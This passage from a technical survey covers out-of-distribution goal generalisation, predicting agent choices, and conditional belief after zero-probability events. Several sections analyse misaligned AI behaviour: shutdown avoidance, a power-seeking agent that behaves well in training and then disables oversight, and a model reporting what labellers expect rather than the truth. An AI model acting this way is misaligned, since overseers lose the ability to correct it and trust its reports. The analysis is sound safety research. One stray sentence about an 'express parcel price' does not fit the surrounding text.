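The first sum averages over reward functions $R$ that the agent might be pursuing, and the second averages over fixed rules $d$ that pursue no goal. The weights $\eta$ are prior probabilities. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward but its paths are, on average, more probable under the first sum than under the second. A reward function tailored to one policy adds little to the first sum if its prior probability is tiny, so the result depends on the priors. Langosco and colleagues calculated both sums only for a small grid world.

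*Goal Misgeneralization* defines consistency with a goal without using priors. A policy's behaviour is consistent with a goal in a setting if the policy performs the corresponding task well there, even if the network doesn't represent the goal internally. In one experiment, an agent gained reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster on contact. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

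This agent's behaviour in training was consistent with both "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters". In the longer tests, its behaviour fell somewhere between the two. An observer who picked the most plausible goal that fit training could therefore have been wrong with either one.

### Training-compatible goals

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) formally defines such a list as the training-compatible goal set. A reward function belongs to this set if, in every state that the agent visited in training, the action that the trained agent takes has the highest expected reward according to that function. For CoinRun, the set includes functions that reward reaching the coin and functions that reward reaching the end of the level.

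A goal that fits the rewards received in training still fits them if the rewards in states that training never visited are rearranged. Krakovna and Kramar use this to argue that a trained agent is likely to avoid being shut down. Suppose an agent in a new situation can either shut down, which gives a reward once, or go to any of nine other new states that it can revisit indefinitely. If the agent gives enough weight to future rewards, shutting down is optimal only when it gives a larger reward than each of the other nine states. If all arrangements of the ten rewards are equally likely, this happens at most one time in ten.

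The calculation assumes that rewards are never negative, that no familiar state is reachable from the new situation, and that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. The last assumption is the weakest. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the cheese was always in the top right-hand corner during training, and the trained agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. A compatible reward function drawn at random could just as well reward going to the bottom left-hand corner when the cheese is elsewhere. Very few such functions would lead the agent to the top right, so the assumption gives the observed behaviour a very low probability. A vaguer hypothesis, that policies acquire habits tied to whatever regularly accompanied reward, predicts this behaviour much better.

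A more basic objection is that a trained policy need not optimise any reward function, apart from ones that merely redescribe its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent had two components, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The actor had learned to move in a direction, while the critic had learned to value a location, so the two did not share a single goal.

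Defenders of the approach can reply that a policy may act as though it maximised a reward function without containing one, much as the bear acts on a belief about food. That claim has to be tested on behaviour, but methods that infer goals from behaviour typically assume that an agent acts optimally, or at least takes better paths more often than worse ones. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) considers these assumptions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively.

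*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* keeps the idea of compatible goals. It treats a motivation as a model of how an AI's outputs depend on its inputs, and makes no claim about what is inside the network. For example, a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and scoring well with a reward model might seek reward for its own sake. It might instead want long-term power, and behave well in training so that developers deploy it unchanged. Or it might have several narrower motives, such as passing tests in one context and flattering the user in another.

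All of these could earn the maximum reward and look the same in training. Once deployed, an agent that wants reward would probably continue to do whatever earns it, while one that wants power might try to disable oversight. The bundle could lead to almost any behaviour, including much the same behaviour as in training. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives, and that this reflection could be the main influence on them.

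### Telling the truth or predicting the label

The same ambiguity affects training for honesty. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) describes an AI that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. For a piece of code $x$, $y(x)$ is the truth about whether it is correct, and $\ell(x)$ is the label the engineer would give it. The AI earns a reward of 1 when its answer matches the label. If every label in training is correct, then $\ell(x)=y(x)$ on all training inputs, so a policy that reports whether the code is correct and a policy that reports what the engineer would say both earn the maximum reward.

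The truthful policy and the policy that predicts the engineer's label differ on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. Checking the training labels more carefully cannot distinguish them, because the labels are already perfect. Labelling errors can favour the policy that predicts the label. If the engineer mislabels 2% of the training code in a way that the AI can learn to predict, that policy earns an average reward of 1, while the truthful policy earns 0.98.

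Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method does not favour any one of several equally capable agents, it may produce one that predicts the label. This establishes that the risk exists, but not how large it is. Real training methods do favour some agents over others because of their inductive biases, including any preference for simpler policies. The theorem does not establish which of the two policies they favour.

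### When the goal is known but the world model is not

An AI that tells the truth and one that predicts the label can have the same beliefs and differ only in their goals. Bellot and colleagues study the opposite case, where an observer knows the goal but not the world model. They represent a world model as a structural causal model, in which each variable is computed from some of the others and from hidden causes. An intervention replaces one of these computations. For example, if a drug holds a patient's blood pressure at a set level, blood pressure no longer depends on its usual causes, but the rest of the model stays the same.

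They make two main assumptions about the agent. The first is optimality, which means that it chooses the decision with the highest expected utility under its own world model. The second is a form of competence that they call grounding. If $V$ stands for all the variables, an agent is grounded in its training environment when

$$\widehat P_d(V)=P_d(V)\quad\text{for every decision } d,$$

where $\widehat P_d$ is the distribution that the agent expects after decision $d$ and $P_d$ is the real one. A grounded agent knows the effect of every decision in training, but it may be wrong about the mechanisms that produce those effects. The observer also knows $P_d$ for every decision, which requires data in which the agent has tried them all.

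Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Patients come in five equally common types, which differ in hidden ways. A blood-pressure variable $Z$ is 1 for types 1 and 4 and 0 for the rest. The table shows which patients recover in training, and which would recover according to two possible world models if a second drug set $Z$ to 1 for everybody.

| Patient type | $Z$ in training | Training: A / B | Model 1, $Z$ fixed at 1: A / B | Model 2, $Z$ fixed at 1: A / B |
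|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Share who recover | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

Both models reproduce the training results exactly, so an AI with either model prefers treatment B in training. The second drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, whose $Z$ was already 1. For the other three types, $Z=1$ is a new condition, and the models predict different recovery rates for all of them. An AI with the first model expects recovery rates of 0.2 with A and 0.8 with B, so it continues to choose B, while an AI with the second expects 0.8 with A and 0.4 with B, so it switches to A. The observer has complete data from training and knows the AI wants patients to recover, but still cannot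 tell which treatment it will choose.

Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it is suboptimal under every world model that fits the data. The agent is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one. With only two treatments to choose between, the definitions are equivalent.

Their Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for weak predictability when an intervention sets $Z$ to some value $z$. If the outcome $Y$ is either 1 (recovery) or 0, and the AI has no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out decision $d^*$ if and only if there is another decision $d$ for which

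$$P_d(Y=1,Z=z)-\bigl[P_{d^*}(Y=1,Z=z)+1-P_{d^*}(Z=z)\bigr]>0.$$

Patients who already had $Z=z$ respond as they did in training. The data don't show how the others will respond to the new condition. The first term is the recovery rate under $d$ if none of the others recover, and the bracket is the rate under $d^*$ if all of them do. So the condition requires the worst case for $d$ to be better than the best case for $d^*$.

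In the medical example, ruling out A would require $0.4-(0.2+0.6)$ to be positive, but it is $-0.4$. For B, the value is $0.2-(0.4+0.6)=-0.8$, so neither treatment can be ruled out. Because the condition is "if and only if", no other analysis of the same data could rule out either treatment without further assumptions.

The condition also depends heavily on how often $Z=z$ in training. If the choice of treatment does not affect $Z$, the left-hand side is at most $2P(Z=z)-1$, so the observer cannot rule out anything unless $Z=z$ in more than half of the training cases. In the medical example, with the same recovery rates among patients with $Z=1$, the observer could predict B only if more than two-thirds of patients had $Z=1$. As $P(Z=z)$ approaches zero, the left-hand side approaches −1, its lowest possible value, and the data become useless for predicting the choice.

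Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who knows that some mechanism will change, but not how, cannot rule out any decision, whatever the training data. Information about the new environment may help. Suppose the AI moves to a hospital with older patients, of whom 90% have $Z=1$, and both the AI and the observer know this figure. B's expected advantage over A among patients with $Z=1$ must then be at least −0.55, but the observer still cannot rule out A. Observing the AI in several environments also narrows the range of possible world models.

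### What competence and optimality buy

Without these two assumptions, the observer could not narrow down what the AI might choose, because the training objective does not depend on what a policy does outside its training distribution. With them, B's expected advantage over A must lie between −0.4 and 0.8, instead of between −1 and 1. In this example, the assumptions narrow the AI's possible beliefs but do not predict its action.

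Bellot and colleagues also relax the assumptions. If the AI's beliefs about the training environment may be off by up to 0.1 in total variation distance (the largest error in the probability of any event), the two lower bounds fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI ignores small differences in expected utility, the observer needs a correspondingly larger gap to rule anything out.

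They also allow for the AI pursuing a proxy for recovery. If the proxy indicates success in at least 90% of the cases where a patient recovers, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If the relation between the proxy and recovery is unknown, both bounds fall to −1. It is unclear how far this result covers goal misgeneralisation. Friedl and colleagues read it as limited to proxies that stay correlated with the real goal when the distribution shifts, but Bellot and colleagues write that the observer need not know how the proxy and the goal are related outside training, because the bounds already allow for that uncertainty.

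The assumption that a real network acts optimally is hardest to justify on unseen inputs, where it would be most useful. Training rewards a policy for using its knowledge on training inputs, and the policy may not use that knowledge on others. After Barzdukas and colleagues trained their model on questions with label A, it refused identical questions with label B. An observer who assumed that the model knew the answers and wanted to give them would have wrongly predicted that it would answer.

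Another theorem helps predict an agent's behaviour only if the observer already knows how the agent behaves in new situations. As Friedl and colleagues recount, Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent with a known, fixed goal acts optimally under every distribution shift in an environment, it must have learned the environment's true causal structure. An observer could then use the real world as the agent's world model, but would first have to establish that the agent acts optimally under every shift.

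These limits apply to observers who see only behaviour. Someone who could read the medical AI's world model from its network would know which of the two models it has and, provided that it acts optimally, which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues hope their results will encourage work on inferring and designing world models directly.

### Predicting goals from the training history

A developer also knows how the policy was trained. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used this knowledge to predict which objects an agent would pursue. They trained 298 agents, all small networks, to navigate mazes towards an object with a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one goal each, and 96 went on to a second stage of training, most of them with a different goal. The other 190 had an irrelevant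 object in the maze during some of their training.

Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. They tested 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs for each pair. Some objects had colours or shapes that had never been part of a goal. The first 108 agents had never seen two objects together in training, so the training objective did not directly constrain their choices.

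The choices were still fairly coherent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, so that the chance of choosing one object over another depended only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent would favour in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This shows that a short list of preferences can summarise much of the agents' behaviour on new inputs, though not that the agents were optimising anything.

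Those preferences reflected the whole training history. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross still valued blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new one. For instance, agents trained on a red diamond and then a red cross cared much less about crosses than agents trained only on a red cross. Shape generally mattered more than colour, a known tendency of this type of network.

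To predict such preferences, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them:

1. Describe each object by a list $\phi$ of ten features (four colours and six shapes), with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the rest.
2. Give the object a value $v=\phi\cdot Sw$. The ten numbers in $w$ change during the simulated training. The matrix $S$ stays fixed, and determines how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how far learning about one feature affects another.
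3. Turn values into choices. The probability of choosing an object is proportional to $e^v$, and reaching neither object counts as an option with value zero.
4. Simulate the first stage of training by changing $w$ in small steps to increase $p+\tau h(p)$. Here $p$ is the probability of reaching the goal, and $h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ is largest when $p$ is one half. The constant $\tau$ keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable.
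5. If there is a second stage, continue from the final $w$ of the first with the new goal.
6. Use the final $w$ to predict the agent's choice between any two objects.

An outer loop fits $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value of $w$ to the observed choices. All the agents share these 57 fitted numbers.

When there is only one object in the maze, the gradient in the fourth step is

$$\nabla_w J=(1-\tau v)\,\sigma(v)\,(1-\sigma(v))\,S^{\mathsf T}\phi,$$

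where $J$ is now the simulated objective $p+\tau h(p)$. The gradient is zero when $v=1/\tau$. Each stage therefore moves $w$ in a single direction until the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$, or close to it.

A simplified case shows why early goals persist. Suppose each feature has an independent value, all values start at zero, and $1/\tau=1.4$. Training on a red diamond raises red and diamond to 0.7 each. A red cross then already has a value of 0.7, so training on it adds only 0.35 each to red and cross. The final values are 1.05 for red, 0.7 for diamond and 0.35 for cross. An agent trained only on a red cross would have 0.7 for both red and cross. The calculation reproduces the persistence of diamond, the strengthening of red and the weaker learning of cross. The same arithmetic divided the correction to the express parcel price equally between two weights.

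In the fitted model, the values of some features change faster than those of others. Training on a red cross raises the value of the cross shape about twice as much as the value of red.

Brown and Young measured prediction error as the average KL divergence from the observed choices, where zero is a perfect match. The method's error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for guessing that all outcomes are equally likely. Fitting a separate score for every object directly to each agent's own choices gave 0.092, the lowest error possible for any model based on such scores. The method predicted the favoured object in 87.7% of pairs, or 79.0% excluding runs that reached neither object.

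These figures come from a fit to all the data, but the error rose only to 0.153 for agents with training histories left out of the fit. A version fitted only to one-stage agents also predicted the two-stage agents reasonably well, with an error of 0.185. Using only the last stage of training raised the error on the full data to 0.204. Ignoring the order of the stages made almost no difference to the error, even though order clearly affected some agents.

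The method does much better than the worst-case bounds because it learns how this kind of network tends to generalise, so it needs many similar agents whose choices are already known. The tests covered new training histories but reused the pairs of objects from fitting, so they do not show that the method can predict choices between kinds of objects it has no data on. All the agents had the same architecture and training algorithm, and Brown and Young trained each one only once. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which suits coloured shapes but may not suit more complicated goals.

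Language model prompts can't be described by a short list of features such as colour and shape. Anthropic has proposed a less formal approach, the persona selection model, which treats a language model as an author or actor that can simulate many characters, including the assistant. We can then predict the reply to an unfamiliar prompt by asking what the assistant character would do. This approach fits the model finetuned on archaic bird names, but only once we know which character the finetuning produced.

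## What should an agent believe after an event it gave probability zero?

To predict an action from a goal and a world model, an observer needs to know what the agent believes once its input has arrived. The usual way to calculate such a belief is the ratio formula

$$P(A\mid B)=\frac{P(A\cap B)}{P(B)},$$

which gives the probability of $A$ once $B$ has happened. If an assistant gave the tag "2026" probability zero and the tag then arrives, the formula becomes 0/0, which has no value.

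Brickhill and Horsten (2016) point out in *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* that an event of probability zero may still be possible, so a theory of rational belief should cover it. Halpern writes in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* that such events also play a critical role in game theory, where a player's best move can depend on how others would respond to a move that nobody expects.

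Statisticians routinely condition on exact values of continuous quantities, such as a temperature, although each value has probability zero. They rely on Kolmogorov's 1933 theory, which *Conditional probability in Rényi spaces* (Taraldsen, 2019) credits with defining the modern concept of conditional probability. Kolmogorov's definition specifies the conditional probabilities for all values together, but leaves them arbitrary on any set of values with total probability zero. The training objective $J$ leaves a policy's replies arbitrary in the same way, so the definition doesn't help with a tag outside the support.

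Hammond (1992), in *Elementary Non-Archimedean Representations of Probability for Decision Theory and Games*, gives an example with a single player. A chance move ends the game with a payoff of 1. With probability zero, the player instead gets to choose between payoffs of 2 and 0. Planning to take the 2 and planning to take the 0 both have an expected payoff of 1, so maximising expected payoff allows either plan, although anyone who actually faced the choice should take the 2. Hammond notes that a lone player could leave this choice out of the plan and decide only if it arose. This no longer works with several players, because one player may need to know what another would do if the choice arose.

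### The five-and-ten problem

The difficulty is worse when the zero-probability event is one of the agent's own actions. Under evidential decision theory, an agent conditions on each available action $a$ and chooses the one with the highest expected utility $\mathbb{E}[U\mid a]$. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, observe that an accurate enough description of a deterministic world gives probability zero to every action the agent will not take. The expected utility of those actions is then undefined, so the agent cannot compare them with the action it chooses.

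Suppose an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. If it is certain that it will take the $5, then

$$P(U=10\mid \text{takes \$10})=\frac{P(U=10\text{ and takes \$10})}{P(\text{takes \$10})}=\frac{0}{0}.$$

If the agent's software fills this gap by giving the $10 option an arbitrary value below 5, the agent takes the $5, just as it was certain it would. Because it never takes the $10, it never observes anything that would correct that value.

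*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a version in which the agent reasons by logical proof and reaches the bad value without any arbitrary choice by its programmer. The agent knows its own source code and that of its universe, which pays out whichever note the agent takes. It searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $x$, and if it takes the $10 it gets $y$". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof with $x>y$, and the $10 otherwise.

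One would expect the search to fail, because taking the $10 really does pay more. However, let $S$ be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that $S$ has a proof. An agent that searches for long enough will find a proof favouring the $5, and will take the $5.
2. The first half of $S$ is then true, because the universe pays out $5.
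3. The second half is also true. The agent does not take the $10, and in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition is true whatever follows it.
4. So if $S$ has a proof, $S$ is true, and the agent's logic is strong enough to prove this.
5. Löb's theorem states that whenever a logic can prove "if $S$ has a proof, then $S$ is true", it can also prove $S$.
6. The agent therefore finds a proof and takes the $5.

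Every step is valid, and the agent believes nothing false. "If the agent takes the $10 it gets $0" is true only because the agent does not take the $10. *Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious counterfactual. Giving the agent more time to think does not help, because the failure occurs whenever the search is long enough.

The agent takes the $5 whenever it finds a suitable proof and the $10 only by default, but an agent without this bias can also go wrong. *Embedded Agency* considers one that searches for any proof of what both actions yield, shortest first, and then takes the action with the higher proven payoff. This agent takes the $10 here, because the correct proof is very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the universe becomes harder to predict. In a more complicated universe with the same payoffs, the agent may find a spurious proof first.

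### Why a little uncertainty is not enough

Pruss (2026), in *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events*, is not entirely satisfied with the reply that the 0/0 should never arise in practice because real agents are never quite certain what they will do. Someone choosing between a doughnut and a year of torture may reason very imperfectly and still have no chance of choosing the torture. The expected utility of the torture is then undefined, although rejecting it seems as rational as any choice could be.

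Even when the probability is positive, the conditional expectation can mislead. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that almost always takes the worse action, and takes the better one only if cosmic rays have damaged its circuits. For example, suppose that an agent takes the $10 only after such damage, and that the damage costs $20 to repair. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{takes \$5}]=5,\qquad \mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{takes \$10}]=10-20=-10,$$

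so the agent prefers the $5. Both figures are correct as forecasts, because anyone who saw this agent take the $10 should infer that it needed repair. But taking the $10 would not cause the damage. As Soares and Fallenstein put it, the distribution may contain spurious correlations about what could lead the agent to take the action.

The agent would value the $10 at −$10 whether the probability of the damage were one in a thousand or one in a trillion, because that probability does not appear in the calculation. The value depends on the circumstances in which the unlikely action occurs, and these cannot be inferred from the action's small probability.

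### Making conditional probability basic

The most direct repair is to stop deriving conditional probabilities from unconditional ones. Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, give a short definition for a finite set of states, based on axioms that Rényi published in 1955. Choose a family of non-empty events on which the agent may have to condition. For each event $G$ in the family, specify a probability distribution $p_G$ such that

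$$p_G(G)=1,\qquad p_G(E)=p_G(F)\,p_F(E)\quad\text{whenever } E\subseteq F\subseteq G,$$

where $F$ also belongs to the family. The result is a conditional probability system. The first condition makes the agent certain of whatever it has learned. The second, the chain rule, relates its beliefs after learning a little to its beliefs after learning more.

If $p_G(F)$ is positive, dividing both sides of the chain rule by it recovers the ratio formula. If $p_G(F)$ is zero, the rule becomes $0=0\times p_F(E)$, which holds for any value of $p_F(E)$. The definition therefore guarantees that the agent has some belief after an event of probability zero, but the agent's earlier belief does not determine which one.

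Rényi instead wanted to handle measures with an infinite total, such as one that gives equal weight to every whole number. Myerson (1986) brought the systems into game theory in *Multistage Games with Communication*, to describe what players expect even after events of probability zero. According to Hammond, Myerson defined them as limits. One starts with distributions that give every state positive probability, calculates all their conditional probabilities by the ratio formula, and includes the values these approach as some of the states' probabilities shrink to zero.

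Popper functions, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, apply the same idea to sentences. Brickhill and Horsten write $C(a,b)$ for the probability of $a$ given $b$ and list four axioms:

- $C(a,a)=1$.
- $C(\cdot,a)$ obeys the ordinary laws of probability for finitely many alternatives, unless $C(\neg a,a)=1$, which marks $a$ as impossible.
- $C(a\wedge b,d)=C(a,d)\,C(b,a\wedge d)$, which is the chain rule again.
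- If $a$ and $b$ are each certain given the other, then conditioning on either gives the same result.

The unconditional probability of a sentence is its probability given a tautology, a sentence that is true whatever happens.

### Backup beliefs and infinitesimals

Lexicographic probability replaces the single prior with a ranked list of distributions $(\mu_0,\mu_1,\ldots)$. *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) developed this approach as a theory of choice. Halpern describes the list as a series of hypotheses. The agent relies on $\mu_0$ until it observes an event that $\mu_0$ gives probability zero, and then uses the first distribution in the list that gives the event positive probability.

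To compare two actions, the agent calculates expected utility under $\mu_0$ and uses the later distributions only to break ties. This solves Hammond's one-player problem. Suppose $\mu_0$ gives probability one to the game ending at once, and $\mu_1$ gives probability one to the player getting to choose. Planning to take the 2 then has expected utilities $(1,2)$, and planning to take the 0 has $(1,0)$. The first entries are equal, so the agent compares the second entries and plans to take the 2.

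Another approach keeps the ratio formula but allows probabilities to be infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Suppose the tag "2026" appears with infinitesimal probability $\epsilon$, and appears and is genuine with probability $\tfrac34\epsilon$. Dividing the second by the first gives an ordinary probability of 75% that the tag is genuine. If a ratio has an infinitesimal part, rounding to the nearest real number removes it.

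Blume and colleagues stated, and Hammond proved, that on a finite set of states, conditional probability systems defined on every non-empty event correspond one to one with lexicographic lists whose distributions have no states in common. Halpern explains how to turn a system into a list. The first distribution gives the system's probabilities when nothing has been ruled out. Each later distribution gives its probabilities after ruling out every state that had positive probability in an earlier distribution. The list ends when no states are left.

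Lists whose distributions overlap can represent preferences that no conditional probability system can. In Halpern's example, $\mu_0$ gives two states equal probability and $\mu_1$ gives the first probability 1. An agent with these beliefs prefers a $1 bet on the first state to a $1 bet on the second, but any increase in the second prize reverses the preference. Infinitesimal probabilities can also represent these preferences, and Halpern proves that on a finite set of states, infinitesimal and lexicographic probabilities represent exactly the same preferences.

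The correspondence is more complicated when there are infinitely many states. *On Conditional Probability Spaces Generated by a Dimensionally Ordered Set of Measures* (Rényi, 1956) represents conditional probabilities by ranked measures, but these can have infinite totals. Halpern shows why ranked probability distributions are not always enough. If someone picks a whole number at random, with all numbers equally likely, some distribution in the list would have to give every number the same positive probability, and enough of these would add up to more than 1. With infinitesimals, each number can have probability $\epsilon$. Brickhill and Horsten nevertheless prove that every Popper function is infinitesimally close to one of their infinitesimal-valued probability functions, and vice versa. A policy that receives inputs of limited length on a digital computer has finitely many possible inputs,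 so the simpler results apply to beliefs about the inputs themselves.

### Two agents with the same prior

None of these approaches determines which conditional belief is right. Suppose an assistant considers three possible states. In state 1 it receives an ordinary prompt from 2025, in state 2 it receives a prompt sent in 2026, and in state 3 a developer tests it with a false date. The table shows two versions of the assistant, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number.

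| | State 1: ordinary 2025 prompt | State 2: genuine 2026 prompt | State 3: test with a false date | Probability of state 2 given that state 1 is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | $1-\varepsilon-\varepsilon^2$ | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon^2$ | $\dfrac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2}=\dfrac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$ |
| Version B | $1-\varepsilon-\varepsilon^2$ | $\varepsilon^2$ | $\varepsilon$ | $\dfrac{\varepsilon^2}{\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2}=\dfrac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$ |

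With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the two versions differ by less than 0.001 on the probability of any event. But if a tag of "2026" rules out state 1, version A assigns 99.9% probability to the date being genuine, while version B assigns 99.9% to it being a test. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, both priors approach $(1,0,0)$, but the probability of state 2 given that state 1 is ruled out approaches 1 in version A and 0 in version B.

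In the limit, both versions are certain of state 1 beforehand. After state 1 is ruled out, version A is certain of state 2 and version B is certain of state 3. Written as lexicographic lists, they share the first distribution and have the next two in opposite orders. Any intermediate belief is also possible. If states 2 and 3 have probabilities $q\varepsilon$ and $(1-q)\varepsilon$, the prior approaches $(1,0,0)$ as $\varepsilon \to 0$, but the probability of state 2 given that state 1 is false is $q$.

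Hammond notes that if only one state has probability zero, the prior determines every conditional probability, because an agent that has ruled out all the other states must be certain of that one. If two or more states have probability zero, the prior does not determine how to divide belief between them once the others are ruled out. This requires at least three states, since at least one must have positive probability.

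The difference affects behaviour. Suppose an assistant earns 1 for using the 2026 date when it is genuine, 1 for saying the date is false when it is in a test, and 0 otherwise. Version A will use the date, and version B will say it is false. Both have the same goal, the same prior in the limit and coherent beliefs, and each acts optimally given its beliefs.

Two agents who share a prior can still disagree after they learn each other's opinions. Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. Yang and Brandenburger construct a case with four states, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, in which Alice and Bob both start certain of $d$. If Alice learns that the state is $b$ or $c$, she becomes certain of $b$. If Bob learns that it is $a$, $b$ or $c$, he becomes certain of $c$. When the state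 is $b$ or $c$, Alice therefore gives $b$ probability 1 and Bob gives it probability 0. Each is certain of the other's opinion, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on.

To restore agreement, Yang and Brandenburger add conditions on the conditional beliefs. One requires, roughly, that Alice and Bob have the same beliefs given any information that both could receive.

### Repairs for actions the agent will not take

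The choice of conditional belief makes no difference in the simplest five-and-ten problem, because taking the $10 pays $10 in every state where the agent does it. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* uses this fact. If the agent gives any positive probability to taking the $10, the ratio formula gives that action its correct value, so the belief that it will certainly take the $5 is extremely unstable.

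The post therefore gives the agent a conditional oracle, an idealised device that reports whether the probability of one event given another is above or below a chosen number. The oracle's answers must be a limit of answers calculated from distributions that give no event probability zero. Taking the $10 has the higher conditional utility in every such distribution, so the agent also takes the $10 in the limit. The post compares this to trembling-hand equilibrium in game theory, which also takes limits as mistakes become rare.

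A later comment on the post described a failure. Suppose two agents make a decision in turn. The first either ends the game with a utility of 0 or passes control to the second, which chooses between ½ and 1. In one stable outcome, the first agent passes control and the second always chooses ½. For example, suppose along the sequence of distributions, the second agent chooses 1 with a tiny probability $\delta$, and in 60% of those cases the first agent has ended the game. Then the expected utility given a choice of 1 is only 0.4, so ½ looks better. As $\delta$ goes to zero, the probability that the first agent ends the game also goes to zero, but the probability that it has done so given a choice of 1 stays at 60%. The outcome therefore depends on a correlation between two events of probability zero, just as it depended on the order of states 2 and 3 for the assistant.

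In the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), Gurkenglas proposed giving every action at least an infinitesimal probability. The agent would never take the worse action, but it could always condition on doing so. Garrabrant replied that this requires a private source of randomness that affects only the action. Conditioning on such randomness is like changing the agent's action from outside the world. The proposal therefore relies on a separation between agent and environment, which an agent reasoning about its own source code lacks.

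Garrabrant also discussed the "chicken rule", under which an agent takes a different action if it proves that it will take a particular one. Given enough time, such an agent can prove the correct value of both notes. The rule can fail if the agent does not draw every consequence of what it proves. For example, the agent might prove "the agent takes the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without separately proving "the agent takes the $5", so the rule would never apply and the spurious proof could still succeed.

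In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Abram Demski defends a more subjective view, in which many beliefs about untaken actions can be rational as long as they are coherent. Demski argues that an agent's expectations about what would happen if it took an action should equal its expectations conditional on taking it. Otherwise, someone could offer the agent a Dutch book, a set of bets that it finds acceptable but that together guarantee a loss. Such arguments have less force when the action has probability zero, because a bet conditional on that action is certain to be called off, so the agent cannot lose money on it.

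Demski nevertheless does not want agents to calculate the consequences of actions by conditioning on them, because of the Troll Bridge problem. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying put, but if it crosses because its logic is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses 10. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to this loss. It would then cross only if its logic were inconsistent, and the troll would blow up the bridge. The agent can follow this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing leads to the loss. It therefore stays put, although it could have crossed safely.

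Demski proposes that the two kinds of expectation should agree in real situations without the agent calculating one from the other. In the hypothetical where the agent has proved that crossing is bad, it could still expect crossing to go well, so it would cross and the argument would fail. Demski says no concrete construction of such an agent exists yet.

Pruss became interested in the problem through Good's theorem, which is usually taken to show that, under certain conditions, more information never makes a perfectly rational agent's choices worse on average. This can be false for imperfect agents, so the theorem seems to need an agent that is certain to choose the best action, but the expected utilities of that agent's other actions are undefined. Pruss thinks one could probably extend the theorem by considering less and less imperfect agents, but would rather not need to. The three-state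 example suggests one reason to avoid this approach, which is that the limit can depend on how the imperfections disappear. In the limit, taking the $10 is worth $10 if the agent's last remaining mistakes come from an unsteady hand, but −$10 if they come from damaged circuits.

### What fixes a trained network's conditional beliefs

AI systems based on language models also predict text about their own actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proposes a theoretical model of such systems, in which a Bayesian agent predicts both its observations and its actions, and reasons according to evidential decision theory. If the true world is among the agent's hypotheses, its predictions converge to the true probabilities. This convergence does not by itself determine what the agent should expect after an action of probability zero, because two hypotheses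 that differ only after that action make the same predictions until the agent takes it.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) after any text. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of any continuation. Together, they form a conditional probability system, where each conditioning event is that the text begins in a particular way. Even an untrained network with random weights forms such a system, so forming one is not evidence that a model's probabilities are reasonable.

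The softmax function that produces these probabilities never gives exactly zero, apart from rounding. A prompt tagged "2026" may therefore have zero probability under the training distribution but a positive probability under the model. This makes the model resemble the versions of the assistant with a small positive $\varepsilon$. The ratio formula works for such a model, but its result depends on the relative sizes of tiny probabilities, and training on 2025 prompts may do little to determine those sizes.

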